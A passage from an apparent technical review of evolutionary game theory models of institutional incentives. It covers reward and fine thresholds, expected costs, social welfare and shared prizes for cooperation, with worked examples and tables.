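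*Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) obtains this threshold for an efficiency of 1. In some other papers, θ is the payoff that the cooperator gains, and the institution pays θ/a. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, so its threshold does not include the factor 1/a.

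### An example with a hundred players

With N = 100, b = 2, c = 1 and a = 1, the payoff gap is 1 + 2/99, or about 1.02.

| β | Cooperation without a reward | θ for 50% | θ for 90% | θ for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27% | 1.02 | 3.24 | 5.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.004% | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.48 |
| 1 | Practically none | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.07 |

At β = 0.01, cooperators must earn 2.22 more than defectors for a reward to achieve 90 per cent cooperation. At β = 1, they need to earn only 0.022 more. The product of β and this surplus is the same in both cases, so a defector who looks at a cooperator copies it with the same probability, 0.5055. This slight bias is enough because it applies at each of the 99 steps between the two uniform states. The step ratio is about 0.978, and the product of 99 such ratios is one ninth, so the population spends nine times as long cooperating as defecting.

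Under weak selection, players hardly respond to payoffs, so producing even this slight bias takes a large payoff difference. For any β above zero, a large enough reward reaches any target below 100 per cent, but the surplus required grows in proportion to 1/β. Duong and Han write that incentives make little difference under weak selection, however strong they are, but this is true only in the limit as β approaches zero.

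Under strong selection, a small increase in the reward can move the population from almost no cooperation to almost full cooperation. At β = 10, the population cooperates 0.004 per cent of the time with a reward of 1.01 and 99.99 per cent of the time with a reward of 1.03. At β = 0.01, the same increase raises cooperation only from 49.7 to 50.2 per cent. An institution that underestimates the payoff gap by 1 per cent therefore loses very little cooperation when selection is weak, but nearly all of it when selection is strong.

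Larger populations need a smaller reward per cooperator, because the bias applies at more steps. At β = 0.1, 90 per cent cooperation requires a reward of 3.66 with 10 players, 1.24 with 100 and 1.02 with 1,000. Total spending need not fall, since there are more cooperators to pay. The benefit b has little effect, and increasing it slightly hinders cooperation. Raising b from 2 to 20 makes cooperation far more valuable to the group, but it also widens the payoff gap among 100 players from 1.02 to 1.20. In the earlier public goods game, with groups of five, r = 2 and a payoff gap of 0.62, 90 per cent cooperation requires a reward of 0.84 at β = 0.1.

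Inefficient rewards must be larger by a factor of 1/a, so with a = 0.8 every θ in the table must be 1.25 times as large. The threshold formula in the 2026 welfare paper by Nguyen and colleagues mistakenly divides only the logarithmic term by a, and not the payoff gap. For a = 0.8, β = 10 and a 90 per cent target, it gives θ = 1.02 instead of 1.28. A reward of 1.02 would raise a cooperator's payoff by only 0.82, which is less than the gap, so the population would almost never cooperate. Another result in the same paper correctly uses g/a.

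The welfare paper and Duong and Han, whose work it builds on, both give the fixation probabilities with the wrong sign in the exponent. With that sign, a larger reward would make a cooperator less likely to take over. Their formula for the long-run frequency is correct. Duong and Han also state that the required reward rises with β for targets above one half, but it actually falls.

### What the target leaves open

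A population that cooperates 90 per cent of the time in the long run may take a long time to start cooperating. At any of the 90 per cent rewards in the table, a single cooperator among 99 defectors takes over with probability 0.025, compared with 0.01 by chance, so about 40 cooperators must appear, on average, before one takes over. Cooperation is still common in the long run because a single defector among 99 cooperators takes over with a probability of only 0.003. For a lone cooperator to take over half the time, the surplus must be about ln 2/β, giving a reward of 1.71 at β = 1 and 7.95 at β = 0.1. An institution that needs results soon must offer considerably more than the long-run threshold.

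The threshold formula also assumes that mutations are very rare. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) dropped this assumption in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*. In their model, the player whose turn it is picks a strategy at random with probability μ and otherwise applies the Fermi rule. They proved that the same condition determines which strategy is more common on average, whatever the mutation rate and selection intensity. In the donation game with a reward, that condition is aθ > g, so the 50 per cent threshold holds even when mutations are frequent.

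Higher targets are much more sensitive to μ. If μ = 0.1 and β = 1, the reward of 1.04 that should produce 90 per cent cooperation produces only about 52 per cent on average. Reaching 90 per cent takes a reward of about 2.1. If μ = 0.2, no reward can raise the average above about 89 per cent, because random choices keep producing new defectors. Antal and colleagues consider high rates of experimentation realistic for people, so the rewards in the table look like lower limits.

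### Why an equal fine has the same effect

If the institution instead fines defectors, lowering each defector's payoff by aθ, cooperators again earn aθ − g more than defectors. T⁺ and T⁻ depend on payoffs only through this difference, so every step has the same probability as under the reward, and the fixation probabilities and long-run frequency are therefore the same. In the example, a fine of 1.24 on each defector produces 90 per cent cooperation at β = 0.1, as does a reward of 1.24 for each cooperator.

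Rewarding each cooperator aθ is equivalent to fining each defector aθ and then paying everyone aθ, and a uniform payment does not affect imitation under the Fermi rule. Players are better off under the reward than under the fine. The institution's spending also differs, because it pays for each cooperator it rewards or each defector it fines.

Under the Moran process, a reward and a fine of the same size have different effects because the level of payoffs matters, not just the difference between them. If cooperators earn 1, defectors earn 2, and fitness is 1 plus the payoff, a reward of 2 for cooperators makes them 4/3 times as fit as defectors, whereas a fine of 2 on defectors makes cooperators twice as fit as defectors.

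Even under rules that depend on payoff differences alone, rewards and fines are equivalent only if the amount per person is fixed. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation*, give each group a fixed budget and find different replicator equations for reward and punishment. In a group of five, a lone cooperator receives the whole reward budget, while five cooperators receive a fifth each. The punishment budget is likewise divided among defectors, so rewards have their strongest effect when cooperators are rare, and fines when defectors are rare.

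The equivalence between fining defectors and rewarding cooperators also does not automatically hold in populations with more than two strategies. Nguyen and colleagues' model of peers and institutions has three cooperating types: plain cooperators, cooperators who give up some of their own payoff to reward other cooperators, and cooperators who do so to punish defectors. A fine on defectors is equivalent to an equal reward for all three types. If the institution rewards only plain cooperators, it also gives them an advantage over the other two types. Nguyen and colleagues find that this policy has little effect, whereas fining defectors works consistently.

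### Games in which the payoff gap varies

In most games, how much more a defector earns depends on how many players cooperate. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2x2 games*, extend the threshold to such games. The N − 1 step ratios now differ, but multiplying them still adds up the payoff differences in the exponent. The formulas for F and θ therefore remain valid if g is the average gap over all populations with 1 to N − 1 cooperators. For a general two-player game this average is

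g = [N(T + P − R − S)/2 + R − P]/(N − 1)

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma among ten players with T = 4, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The gap between a defector's payoff and a cooperator's grows from 1.33 with one cooperator to 2.22 with nine, and averages 1.78. A reward of 1.8 exceeds this average, so at β = 1 the population spends 55 per cent of the time cooperating if mutations are rare enough. But cooperators then earn more than defectors only when there are at most five cooperators. The reward must exceed 2.22 for cooperators to earn more regardless of how many there are.

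Very different games can have the same average gap. In two more examples from the same paper, a snowdrift game (T = 3, R = 2, S = 1, P = 0) and a stag hunt (R = 3, T = 2, P = 1, S = 0), the average gap with ten players is 0.22, and at β = 1 both games need a reward of 0.47 for a 90 per cent target. In the snowdrift game, this reward moves the population towards a mixture with about six cooperators. In the stag hunt, cooperators tend to decrease when there are three or fewer and increase when there are four or more. The rare-mutation approximation usually fails for the snowdrift game, so the long-run frequency is a poor guide to that game.

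In bistable games, cooperation can take a very long time to become established, as Antal and colleagues warn. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0), now with 100 players and β = 1, the average gap is 1.53, and a reward of 1.6 gives a long-run cooperation frequency of 99.9 per cent. Yet cooperators are at a disadvantage until there are 43 of them, and a lone cooperator takes over only about once in 190,000 attempts. If one step in 500 produces a mutant, an all-defecting population takes about a million updates per player to become cooperative. A reward above 2 would remove most of this delay, because even a lone cooperator would then earn at least about as much as the defectors.

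Because the long-run frequency depends only on the sum of the payoff differences, an institution can concentrate its rewards on certain numbers of cooperators. Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, consider rewards that stop once there are more than t cooperators. To achieve the same long-run frequency, each reward must be (N − 1)/t times as large as it would be without the cutoff.

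The 2025 paper by Duong and colleagues also covers the collective-risk game, a common model of climate action. In one version, each member of a group of five has an endowment of 1 and can contribute 0.1. If fewer than two members contribute, everyone loses the endowment with a probability called the risk. A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other four members contributes. With a risk of 0.7 in a very large population, contributors earn more than defectors when between 4 and 61 per cent of players contribute, so 4 per cent is a threshold and 61 per cent is a stable mixture.

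With 20 players, the average gap is 0.053 at a risk of 0.3 and −0.011 at a risk of 0.7, so at the higher risk full cooperation is more common than full defection even without a reward. For a 90 per cent target at β = 10, the formula gives a reward of 0.064 at the lower risk and 0.001 at the higher. Neither reward is large enough to make contributing the better choice for every number of contributors. When almost nobody or almost everybody contributes, the only effect of another contribution is to lower the player's own payoff by 0.1, so the reward must exceed 0.1 whatever the risk.

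## What rewards cost and whether society gains

The threshold formula gives the reward for each cooperator. The institution's total cost also depends on the number of cooperators and how long it pays them. Whether society gains is a separate question, because only the money lost before it reaches players leaves the population.

### The expected bill for one contest

The usual calculation comes from *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation*, a 2018 paper by The Anh Han and Long Tran-Thanh. A contest begins when a mutation produces a single cooperator among defectors or a single defector among cooperators, and it ends when one strategy has taken over. Han and Tran-Thanh assume that both beginnings are equally likely. In every step of the contest, the institution pays θ to each cooperator. If the population spends v(i) steps on average with i cooperators,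 the expected cost is

E(θ) = θ × (v(1) + 2v(2) + … + (N − 1)v(N − 1))

The sum in brackets is the expected number of individual payments. With M for this number, E = θM.

Duong and Han worked out v(i) exactly for games with a constant payoff gap. Let x = β(aθ − g), which is positive when the reward exceeds the gap. If the contest begins with a lone cooperator, the expected number of steps with i cooperators is

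N²/(i(N − i)) × (1 + e^(−x))(1 − e^(−(N−i)x))/(1 − e^(−Nx))

The part before the multiplication sign is the average number of steps before the number of cooperators changes. It is largest when one strategy is rare, because the two players drawn then usually have the same strategy. The rest of the formula is the expected number of separate arrivals at i. A similar formula applies to contests that begin with a single defector, and v(i) is the average of the two.

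With 100 players, a reward that exactly cancels the payoff gap leads to about 51,800 payments. Under very strong selection, a smaller reward leads to about 25,900 payments and a larger one to about 30,900. Contests last longest when neither strategy has a clear advantage, averaging about 1,035 steps if the reward cancels the gap and about 570 under very strong selection in either direction.

### When a larger reward costs less

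Raising the reward increases each payment, but it also shortens the contest once the reward exceeds the gap. The table shows the result for the earlier donation game with 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, a = 1 and β = 10, where the gap is 1.0202.

| Reward θ | Long-run cooperation | Payments M | Expected cost θM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Practically none | 47,100 | 47,100 |
| 1.0224 | 90% | 52,000 | 53,200 |
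| 1.10 | Practically 100% | 42,800 | 47,100 |
| 1.25 | Practically 100% | 33,700 | 42,100 |
| 1.50 | Practically 100% | 31,100 | 46,700 |
| 2.00 | Practically 100% | 30,900 | 61,800 |

The reward of 1.25 costs about a fifth less than the one that only just achieves 90 per cent cooperation. Rewards above 1.25 hardly shorten the contest any further, so the cost rises again.

Under weaker selection, M falls too gradually to make up for the larger payments. Duong and Han proved that a critical selection intensity separates the two cases. At or below it, the cost never falls as θ rises, so the threshold reward is the cheapest that meets a target. Above it, the cost rises, falls and rises again, so the institution has to compare the threshold reward with the reward at the bottom of the dip. They proved this exact shape for populations of up to 100 and conjecture that it holds for all sizes. With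 b = 1.8 and c = 1, the critical β is 5.75 for three players and 3.04 for fifty. For the game in the table, it is about 2.9.

In the three-player case, the choice of reward depends on the target level of cooperation. At β = 10, a reward of 1.845 achieves 25 per cent cooperation at a cost of 23.6, the lowest cost for that target. The smallest reward that reaches 70 per cent is 1.94, which costs 26.4, but a larger reward of 2.16 costs only 25.6 and raises cooperation above 99 per cent.

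Duong and Han also compared rewards with fines of the same size θ, both with an efficiency of 1. Rewards cost less than fines if θ is below the gap and more if it is above. This is because an incentive too small to close the gap leaves few cooperators to reward, while one large enough to close it leaves few defectors to fine.

### Switching between rewards and fines

Because equal rewards and fines have the same effect on Fermi imitators, an institution can alternate between them without changing how strategies spread. Duong, Durbac and Han (2023), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, study an institution that either rewards every cooperator or fines every defector, whichever costs less. If both incentives are equally efficient, the institution rewards cooperators when they are the minority and fines defectors when they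 are.

This hybrid scheme never costs more than rewards or fines alone, and often costs far less. With 100 players and an incentive that cancels the gap, the expected number of payments falls from 51,800 to about 13,800. The saving grows with the population size N, because the cost of the hybrid scheme grows as N², while that of rewards alone grows as N² ln N. If one instrument is at least N − 1 times as efficient as the other, it is always cheaper, so the hybrid scheme offers no advantage.

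The cost of the hybrid scheme also has a dip under strong selection. With three players, b = 2 and c = 1, the dip appears at β = 3.67, compared with 5.46 for rewards alone. Duong and colleagues note that the institution must know the number of cooperators at every step. It also needs the power to fine people, which a charity or an employer's bonus scheme may not have.

### Paying only while cooperators are scarce

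An institution that can only reward may save money by stopping payments once there are more than t cooperators, but each payment must then be larger. In Han and Tran-Thanh's example, with 100 players, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.1, a reward of 5 achieves 99 per cent cooperation if the institution pays it when there are at most 30 cooperators. If it pays only when there are at most 4, it needs a reward of 40 to achieve the same level.

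Han and Tran-Thanh found that, for a given reward, an intermediate t was cheapest at β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, while paying at every level was cheapest at β = 1. Under weak selection (β = 0.001), achieving 90 per cent cooperation by paying at every level takes a reward of 23 and costs about 1.2 million. If the institution stops paying at 50 cooperators, it must pay each of them 46, but the expected cost falls to about 540,000.

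Strong selection reverses the result because a reward above the gap favours cooperators only up to t cooperators. Beyond t, defectors earn more again, so the population moves towards a mixture with about t cooperators, as in a snowdrift game. If selection is weak, chance can still move the population from there to full cooperation. With 90 cooperators among 100 players and no further payments, cooperation takes over 36 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, but only about four times in 100,000 at β = 1. At β = 1, a population whose rewards stop at 50 cooperators would therefore stay near 50 for an extremely long time, and the institution would keep paying.

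In their 2024 paper, Duong and colleagues analysed the extreme case t = 1, in which the institution pays only a lone cooperator. The cost then rises with θ at every selection intensity. As β grows without limit, the cost becomes infinite for any reward above the gap, because a second player soon imitates the rewarded cooperator, the reward stops, one of the two goes back to defecting, and the cycle repeats. Even at β = 0.1, achieving 90 per cent cooperation among 100 players would take a reward of 123 and cost more than 10,000 times as much as paying at every level. Calculations for three and four players suggest that the dip in cost appears only if the institution pays at every level.

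### Welfare over one contest

Nguyen and colleagues replaced cost with social welfare, the players' total payoff minus the institution's spending. Each cooperator in the donation game adds b − c to welfare, and the reward adds aθ − θ. With i cooperators, welfare in one step is therefore

i × (b − c + (a − 1)θ)

For the public goods game, c(r − 1) replaces b − c. Adding up welfare over a whole contest gives

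contest welfare = M × (b − c + (a − 1)θ)

where M is the same expected number of payments as before.

If a = 1, the reward only transfers money and θ disappears from the bracket. Contest welfare then depends only on M, so as θ increases, welfare rises to a peak just above the gap and then falls. In the example with 100 players and β = 10, the peak is at θ = 1.024.

If a is below 1, part of every payment is lost. A reward that closes the gap costs g/a and wastes (1 − a)g/a on each cooperator. This waste equals the entire gain b − c when a falls to

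a* = (c(N − 1) + b)/(Nb)

With N = 100, b = 2 and c = 1, a* is 0.505. Below that efficiency, any reward large enough to close the gap makes welfare negative. According to one clause of the paper's main theorem, welfare in this range does not fall as the reward grows further, provided selection is weak enough, but the proof shows that it does not rise. Above a*, closing the gap leaves a positive surplus, which shrinks as the reward grows.

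Nguyen and colleagues proved that the best reward is either zero or close to g/a, differing from g/a by at most a constant divided by aβ. A computer search therefore needs to check only zero and a short interval around g/a. In their example with a = 0.8, the best reward is zero under weak selection and jumps to near g/a once β passes a critical value.

The proof assumes that a is below 1. If a is above 1, every unit spent adds more than one unit to payoffs, so welfare eventually grows without limit as θ rises and no best reward exists. The same reasoning would justify unlimited payments to defectors, because the extra value of a reward never runs out in the model.

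### After the contest

Both measures cover only the period until one strategy has taken over. If that strategy is cooperation, however, the institution still has to pay Nθ in every step until the next defector appears, because without the reward that defector would have the advantage. If the player chosen in each step mutates with probability 0.0001, the next defector appears in a fully cooperative population of 100 after 10,000 steps on average. At θ = 1.024 the institution pays about a million in that time, roughly 20 times the expected cost of a contest.

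Duong and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in the hybrid paper. They say their results apply to an intermediate period, long enough for one strategy to win but too short for the next mutant to appear. They add that in the long run, the two kinds of contest should have weights F and 1 − F rather than one half each, where F is the long-run cooperation frequency. Their corrected formula still leaves out spending between contests.

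When mutations are very rare, nearly all the time falls between contests. The average cost per step is then close to F × Nθ, which rises with θ at every selection intensity. The dip in cost therefore occurs only within single contests, and an institution that must maintain cooperation indefinitely cannot save money by offering larger rewards. The hybrid scheme costs nothing once everybody cooperates, because there are no defectors to fine, so its long-run advantage over rewards is even larger than in the contest figures.

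Long-run welfare per step is close to

W = F × N(b − c + (a − 1)θ)

The following comparison of W with contest welfare is a new calculation, not a result from Nguyen and colleagues. It uses their formula and donation game with N = 100, b = 2 and c = 1.

| a | β | Reward θ | Long-run cooperation | Contest welfare | Long-run welfare per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Practically none | 25,900 | Practically 0 |
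| 1 | 10 | 1.024 | 98% | 52,000 | 98 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 | Practically 100% | 31,100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.004% | 49,400 | 0.004 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.68 | 96% | 34,600 | 64 |

At a = 1 and β = 10, contest welfare is 40 per cent lower with a reward of 1.5 than with one of 1.024, but only because the contest is shorter. The larger reward produces slightly more cooperation and wastes nothing. Because contest welfare is a total over the contest, it gives more weight to rewards near g/a, where contests last longest, and leaves out the benefits that follow a quick victory for cooperation.

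The disagreement is worse at a = 0.8 and β = 0.1. Contest welfare is highest with no reward, but the population then almost never cooperates. Long-run welfare is highest at a reward of about 1.68, even though a fifth of the money is lost.

Under strong selection, the two measures often peak at similar rewards. At a = 0.8 and β = 10, contest welfare is highest at a reward of about 1.28 and long-run welfare at about 1.29. But whether any reward is worth offering can depend on the measure. In this game, a reward can raise contest welfare only if a exceeds about 0.67, but it can raise long-run welfare once a exceeds a* = 0.505. The theorem that the best reward is zero or near g/a is therefore a useful guide to the size of a reward under strong selection, but not to whether society should offer one.

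### Rewards compared with fines

A fine reduces welfare twice, because the institution pays to impose it and the defector loses payoff. Let â be the efficiency of fines, so that spending θ on a defector lowers its payoff by âθ. Nguyen and colleagues compare a reward and a fine that give cooperators the same advantage D, so cooperators and defectors compete in the same way under either. In each step, the reward reduces welfare by (1/a − 1)D per cooperator, while the fine reduces it by (1/â + 1)D per defector.

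Which of them gives higher contest welfare depends on how many cooperators and defectors there are over the course of the contest. With H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1), let p = H + 1/(N − 1) and q = H + 1. The reward is at least as good at every size of incentive exactly when

a ≥ âq/(p + â(p + q))

If rewards and fines are equally efficient, this becomes a ≥ (q − p)/(q + p). With 100 players, an efficiency of about 0.087 is enough, so rewards could lose more than nine tenths of the money and still do better than fines. If a is at least 0.54, rewards do better however efficient fines are. In one of the paper's examples, where a = 0.3, rewards do better at every size if â = 0.45, but fines do better at some intermediate sizes if â = 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a positive fine usually maximised contest welfare only when b was very large relative to c, as with b = 5 and c = 0.2.

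The condition is so easy to meet because the contest formula counts cooperators and defectors about equally. With 100 players, the expected number of payments to cooperators is at most 1.19 times the expected number of fines. In the long run, however, a successful incentive makes almost everyone a cooperator. Rewards then waste money on nearly the whole population, while fines are rarely needed.

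Replacing the contest averages with F and 1 − F gives a different condition. If both instruments have the same efficiency a below 1, rewards yield higher long-run welfare only if

F ≤ (1 + a)/2

At a = 0.9, rewards are better than fines up to 95 per cent cooperation, and fines are better above that. At a = 0.087, the threshold is 54 per cent. When a is at least 1, rewards waste nothing and never do worse than fines. The claim that rewards almost always beat fines therefore depends on using the contest measure or on losing very little money in delivery.

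### When players make mistakes

The long-run advantage of fines depends on defectors being almost absent from a cooperative population and on a punishing institution costing nothing when it has nobody to punish. Dong, Sasaki and Zhang (2019), in *The competitive advantage of institutional reward*, drop both assumptions. They judge incentives by a group's average payoff, arguing that groups with higher payoffs, not those with more cooperation, survive competition with other groups.

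In this public goods game, every player must pay a fee before the game starts. An institution divides each group's fees among the cooperators as a reward, uses them to fine the defectors, or spends part on rewards and part on fines. Money set aside for fines is lost even if everyone cooperates. The population is very large, and players follow the replicator equation with an extra term for decision errors, in which a player picks a strategy at random with probability μ.

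Without errors, the best incentive depends on the size of the fee. With groups of four, r = 2 and c = 1, a fee below 0.125 has no effect on cooperation and a fee above 0.5 makes everyone cooperate under any of the three schemes. Rewards give the highest average payoff in both ranges, because fines would only destroy payoff or tie up money. Between these limits, a mixture does best. At a fee of 0.25:

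- Rewards alone lead to 46 per cent cooperation and an average payoff of 0.43.
- Fines alone can sustain full cooperation with an average payoff of 0.75, but only if at least 54 per cent of players cooperate at the start.
- A mixture that spends just under two thirds of the money on rewards can sustain full cooperation with an average payoff of almost 0.92.

The mixture works because fines from a fixed budget are strongest when defectors are rare. In a group of four, a unit spent on fines deters a lone defector four times as strongly as a unit spent on rewards. Dong and colleagues choose the largest share of rewards that still keeps full cooperation stable, which leaves almost no margin. If more than a few players defect, several of them often split one fine, and defecting again earns more than cooperating. At a fee of 0.25 and a reward share of two thirds, cooperation then falls to about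 39 per cent.

This fragility explains why even rare errors change the result. With μ = 0.01, the finely balanced mixture no longer keeps the average payoff high at every intermediate fee. As the fee rises from 0 to 1, the best incentive changes from rewards to fines, then to an equal split, then to the finely balanced mixture, and finally back to rewards. With μ = 0.1, rewards give the highest average payoff at every fee, and Dong and colleagues found the same for all the group sizes and multiplication factors they tried.

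At this error rate, rewards give a higher average payoff than fines even where fines produce more cooperation. With a fee of 0.5 and Dong and colleagues' selection strength, which halves the effect of payoffs, fines lead to 93 per cent cooperation and rewards to 71 per cent. Yet the average payoff is 0.30 with fines and 0.70 with rewards. Errors keep producing defectors, so the institution keeps destroying payoff through fines, whereas nearly all the reward money returns to the players.

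The result also held when the institution sometimes rewarded or fined the wrong player, when it singled out one player per group, and when the money gained or lost value on its way to the recipients. The error rate at which rewards take over would differ under the Fermi rule, because that rate depends on how fast imitation removes the strategies that errors bring back.

Most of the difference in the last example comes from the standing cost of punishment. If the institution returned unspent money equally to all players, their behaviour would stay the same and the average payoff with fines would rise from 0.30 to 0.67, just short of the 0.70 with rewards. An inspectorate with a permanent staff resembles the original model, while a fine that costs money only when imposed is closer to the models of Duong and Han.

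## A fixed prize shared among all cooperators

The institution distributes a fixed total prize B among all cooperators, so each cooperator's share shrinks as others join. Cuesta and colleagues call this game the shared reward dilemma and find all its equilibria.

### The scaled prize and the defection ratio

Players form groups of n. Each plays a prisoner's dilemma with the n − 1 others and adds up the payoffs, and an outside source then divides B equally among the group's cooperators. If the group has k cooperators, each of them earns

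(k − 1)R + (n − k)S + B/k

and each defector earns

kT + (n − 1 − k)P

When everyone cooperates, each share is B/n. A player who switches to defection loses that share but gains T − R in each of n − 1 games. Full cooperation is therefore stable once B reaches n(n − 1)(T − R). Dividing the prize by this amount gives the scaled prize:

s = B/(n(n − 1)(T − R))

Full cooperation is stable if s is at least 1.

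When everyone defects, the first player to cooperate receives the whole prize and gives up P − S in each game. Cooperating pays for that player if B exceeds (n − 1)(P − S). In terms of s, this condition is s > 1/(nζ), where ζ is the defection ratio:

ζ = (T − R)/(P − S)

The ratio ζ is a player's gain from defecting against a cooperator divided by its gain from defecting against a defector. In the donation game both gains are c, so ζ = 1. When ζ is small, a player gives up much more by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. The equilibria depend only on s, ζ and n.

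Unlike a per-head reward, a prize B in a two-player game adds B to S but only B/2 to R, because two cooperators have to share it. As *Emergence and resilience of cooperation in the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, the donation game then becomes a snowdrift game when B is between c and 2c, and a harmony game when B is above 2c. With c = 1 and B = 1.5, two thirds of a large population cooperate, whereas a per-head reward never produces a mixture of cooperators and defectors in the donation game.

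### Five players in a donation game

Suppose groups of five are drawn at random from a very large population, with c = 1 and a prize of 10 for each group. Cooperating costs a player 4, one unit in each of four games. A lone cooperator receives the full 10, for a net gain of 6. If all five cooperate, each receives 2 and would do better by defecting. The scaled prize is 10/20 = 0.5.

To find the outcome, let x be the share of cooperators in the population. A group contains at least one cooperator, and so pays out its prize, with probability 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. Since a group has nx cooperators on average, a cooperator's expected share is

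B(1 − (1 − x)ⁿ)/(nx)

Cooperators and defectors earn the same when this equals (n − 1)c, or equivalently when

x = s(1 − (1 − x)ⁿ)

With s = 0.5 and n = 5, the solution is x = 0.48. If cooperation rises to 60 per cent, the expected share falls to 3.3, less than the cost of 4, and cooperators decline. If cooperation falls to 30 per cent, the expected share rises to 5.5 and cooperators increase. The mixture is therefore stable under both the replicator equation and the Fermi rule.

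Cooperation is 11 per cent with a prize of 5, 48 per cent with a prize of 10 and 75 per cent with a prize of 15. Nobody cooperates when the prize is below 4, and everybody does when it is 20 or more. Cuesta and colleagues note that the benefit b does not affect these figures, since a player receives the same donations whether or not it cooperates.

The 48 per cent is an average over many randomly formed groups. In one fixed group of five rational players, exactly two would cooperate. Each would receive 5, which exceeds the cost of 4, but a third cooperator would reduce every share to 3.3.

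### Three kinds of response to a larger prize

In the donation game, cooperation rises smoothly with the prize. Cuesta and colleagues prove that this holds whenever ζ is at least 1/2, and that cooperation jumps suddenly when ζ is smaller. The table gives the stable outcomes for groups of three or more, where s_c is the scaled prize at which the jump occurs.

| Defection ratio | Scaled prize | Stable outcomes |
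|---|---|---|
| ζ ≥ 1/2 | Up to 1/(nζ) | Full defection |
| | From 1/(nζ) to 1 | A mixture with more cooperators as the prize grows |
| | Above 1 | Full cooperation |
| 1/n ≤ ζ < 1/2 | Up to 1/(nζ) | Full defection |
| | From 1/(nζ) to 1 | A mixture |
| | From 1 to s_c | A mixture or full cooperation, depending on the start |
| | Above s_c | Full cooperation |
| ζ < 1/n | Up to 1 | Full defection |
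| | From 1 to 1/(nζ) | Full defection or full cooperation, depending on the start |
| | From 1/(nζ) to s_c | A mixture or full cooperation, depending on the start |
| | Above s_c | Full cooperation |

Groups of three with ζ = 0.3 belong to the last case. A prize just above s = 1 can sustain full cooperation but cannot create it from a few cooperators. At s = 1.05, more than 96 per cent of players must already cooperate for cooperation to spread. Above s = 1.11, a few cooperators can survive among defectors, and at about s = 1.24 cooperation jumps from 56 to 100 per cent. If the prize later drops below s = 1, cooperation collapses to zero.

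As groups grow, 1/n shrinks towards zero and the last case disappears. The jump then has a simple formula:

s_c = 1/(4ζ(1 − ζ))

For ζ = 0.2 this is 1.56.

### Why cooperation jumps and then persists

A prisoner's dilemma with T = 8, R = 7, P = 5 and S = 0 has ζ = 0.2. In a large group with a share x of cooperators, cooperating costs a player 5 − 4x per game on average: 5 when everyone else defects and 1 when everyone else cooperates. The prize gives each cooperator s/x per game. As cooperation spreads, the cost of cooperating and the share of the prize both fall, and cooperators earn more than defectors when

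s > x(5 − 4x)

The right-hand side is the cooperators' combined cost, per player and per game. It is small when there are few cooperators, peaks at 1.56 when 62.5 per cent of players cooperate, and falls to 1 when all do. A population that starts with few cooperators therefore needs a prize above 1.56 to get past the peak, while one that already cooperates needs a prize of at least 1.

| Scaled prize | Outcome from few cooperators | Threshold for full cooperation | Outcome from full cooperation |
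|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | None | 11% |
| 0.99 | 25% | None | 25% |
| 1.2 | 32% | 93% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 100% | None | 100% |

If the institution raises the prize slowly from zero, cooperation increases gradually to about 60 per cent and then jumps to 100 per cent as s passes 1.56. If it then lowers the prize, cooperation stays at 100 per cent until s falls below 1, when it drops to 25 per cent. The outcome depends on the prize's history as well as its present size, which is called hysteresis. The institution can therefore pay the larger prize until everyone cooperates and then cut it by more than a third, provided it keeps s safely above 1.

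The combined cost is highest at x = 1/(2(1 − ζ)). If ζ is 1/2 or more, that point is at or beyond full cooperation, so the combined cost rises all the way to full cooperation, with no peak to get past. In the donation game, the combined cost is proportional to the number of cooperators, so there is no such saving, and each level of cooperation needs its own prize for as long as that level is to last.

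The threshold in the table is the share of cooperators above which cooperation spreads to everyone, and it falls as the prize grows. At s = 1.5 the threshold is 75 per cent. If slightly more than 75 per cent cooperate, cooperation spreads to everyone, and if slightly fewer do, defectors earn more and cooperation declines to 50 per cent. A larger prize covers the combined cost over a wider range, so fewer cooperators are enough to start the spread to full cooperation. The threshold is also a Nash equilibrium of the one-off game, meaning that if each player cooperates with that probability, nobody gains by deviating alone. This probability falls from 0.93 at s = 1.2 to 0.75 at s = 1.5, but that does not mean a larger prize makes people cooperate less, because a population never settles at this equilibrium.

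Groups need not be very large for this to happen. *Rewarding cooperation in social dilemmas* (Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues, 2007), an earlier version of the paper, gives a quick test that also applies to many other games. The test uses a list of how much more a cooperator would earn than a defector when 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1 of the other group members cooperate. The number of interior fixed points cannot exceed the number of sign changes in this list. For ten players with the payoffs above and a prize of 135 (s = 1.5), the differences are 90, 26.5, 8, 0.75, −2, −2.5, −1.7, −0.1, 2 and 4.5. They change sign twice, so there can be at most one stable mixture and one threshold.

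That example also reveals an error in the upper limit that both versions of the paper derive for s_c. For n = 10 and ζ = 0.2, the limit in the proof is 1.49, but the jump comes at 1.56, almost exactly where it does in very large groups. The limit is too low because of a mistake in combining two equations, but the equilibrium cases don't depend on this limit.

### Prizes for a minimum number of volunteers

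In the prisoner's dilemma, a prize has to cover the whole cost of cooperating, but it can be much smaller in a game where players sometimes gain by cooperating even without a prize. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* applies the shared prize to groups that need a minimum number of volunteers. Volunteering costs c, and if there are too few volunteers, everyone in the group loses more than c. A player's decision to volunteer changes the outcome only when the rest of the group is exactly one volunteer short of the minimum.

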